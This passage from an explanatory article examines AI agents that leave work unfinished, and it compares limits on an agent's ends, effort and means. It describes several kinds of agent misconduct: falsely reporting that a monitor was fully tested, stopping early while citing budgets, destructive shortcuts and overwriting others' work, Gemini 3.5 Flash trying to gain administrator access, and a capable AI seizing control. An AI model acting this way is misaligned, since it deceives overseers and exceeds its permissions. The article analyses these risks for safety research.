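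The author hopes for the opposite effect on work that is hard to check, where an agent that no longer needs to chase a score might put more attention into being useful. That depends on the agent's other motives. If it also wanted power, that desire could drive its behavior once its easily satisfied preferences were met. Developers would also have to find out what the agent wants, and Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when the author tried to elicit them.

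### Why unfinished work could make AI less safe

One reason to take the risk of lower effort seriously, according to Greenblatt, is that agents that do poor work where nobody can check will hold back research on making AI safe more than research on making it more capable, because safety research is often harder to check. He thinks the difference is modest so far but expects it to grow as companies fix the more noticeable faults.

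Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a monitoring system against 40 ways of evading it. The agent tries 12, the monitor catches them all, and the agent reports that the monitor works. An untested way around the monitor may go unnoticed until some other agent uses it, whereas a shop's customers will eventually complain about a wrong currency.

If an agent leaves work unfinished and wastes part of its ability on making that work look good, researchers also need a more capable model to get the same help, and a more capable model brings more risk. Greenblatt expects people to eventually hand over almost all safety research to AIs, perhaps in a great hurry. Those AIs would have to make sure that their successors were safe, and even experts would struggle to judge the results.

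This argument matters less if people can slow AI development or keep doing the hardest research themselves. Greenblatt thinks that once AIs are capable enough, the only good alternative to handing the work over to them is buying time. But even with more time, a false report that a safety test was complete would endanger anyone who relied on it.

He also does not think that a very capable AI would be safe if it wanted only to look successful. It might seize control because that was the most reliable way to make sure it looked successful. The capped paperclip maker has the same problem, since extreme steps can be justified as a way to make sure of reaching even a modest goal.

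### Limits on ends, effort and means

People who want agents to finish their tasks and people who want agents to have limited aims can both be right, because a limit can apply to what an agent tries to achieve, how hard it works, or what it may do along the way.

| Limit | Example in the shop's code | What could go wrong with this limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Convert these 40 places and add nothing else | The agent overwrites a colleague's work to get it done |
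| Effort | Use at most 30,000 tokens | The agent stops at 12, or takes a quick and destructive shortcut |
| Means | Edit only the price code and leave the tests alone | The agent obeys and does almost nothing |

An agent can do a task thoroughly and stay within its limits whenever some course of action satisfies both. Converting all 40 places while leaving the rest of the code alone is an ordinary request, but it becomes impossible if the agent isn't allowed to edit some of those places. A safe agent would then put the limit ahead of the goal, convert the places it is allowed to edit, and report the ones it left unconverted. Agents that keep going when blocked sometimes put the goal first instead, as when Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator access.

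Even a finite task leaves open how sure the agent should be that it has finished. An agent that tried to be as sure as possible could keep testing forever. It also needs an aspiration level for checking, such as a search that finds no remaining calls to the old function and one successful test of each page. Stopping there would be satisficing in Simon's sense, with a level high enough to complete the task.

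Limits on effort look like the weakest protection. Deleting a whole folder takes almost no effort, and Greenblatt's agents used their budgets as excuses to stop. Limits on means have better evidence, because Qu and colleagues found far less overreach when the prompt stated the limits or the product asked before continuing. But their measure of overreach doesn't count unfinished work, and an agent that often stops to ask may also leave more undone. Researchers could test this by running agents with and without a statement of what they may touch, and scoring each run for both overreach and unfinished work.
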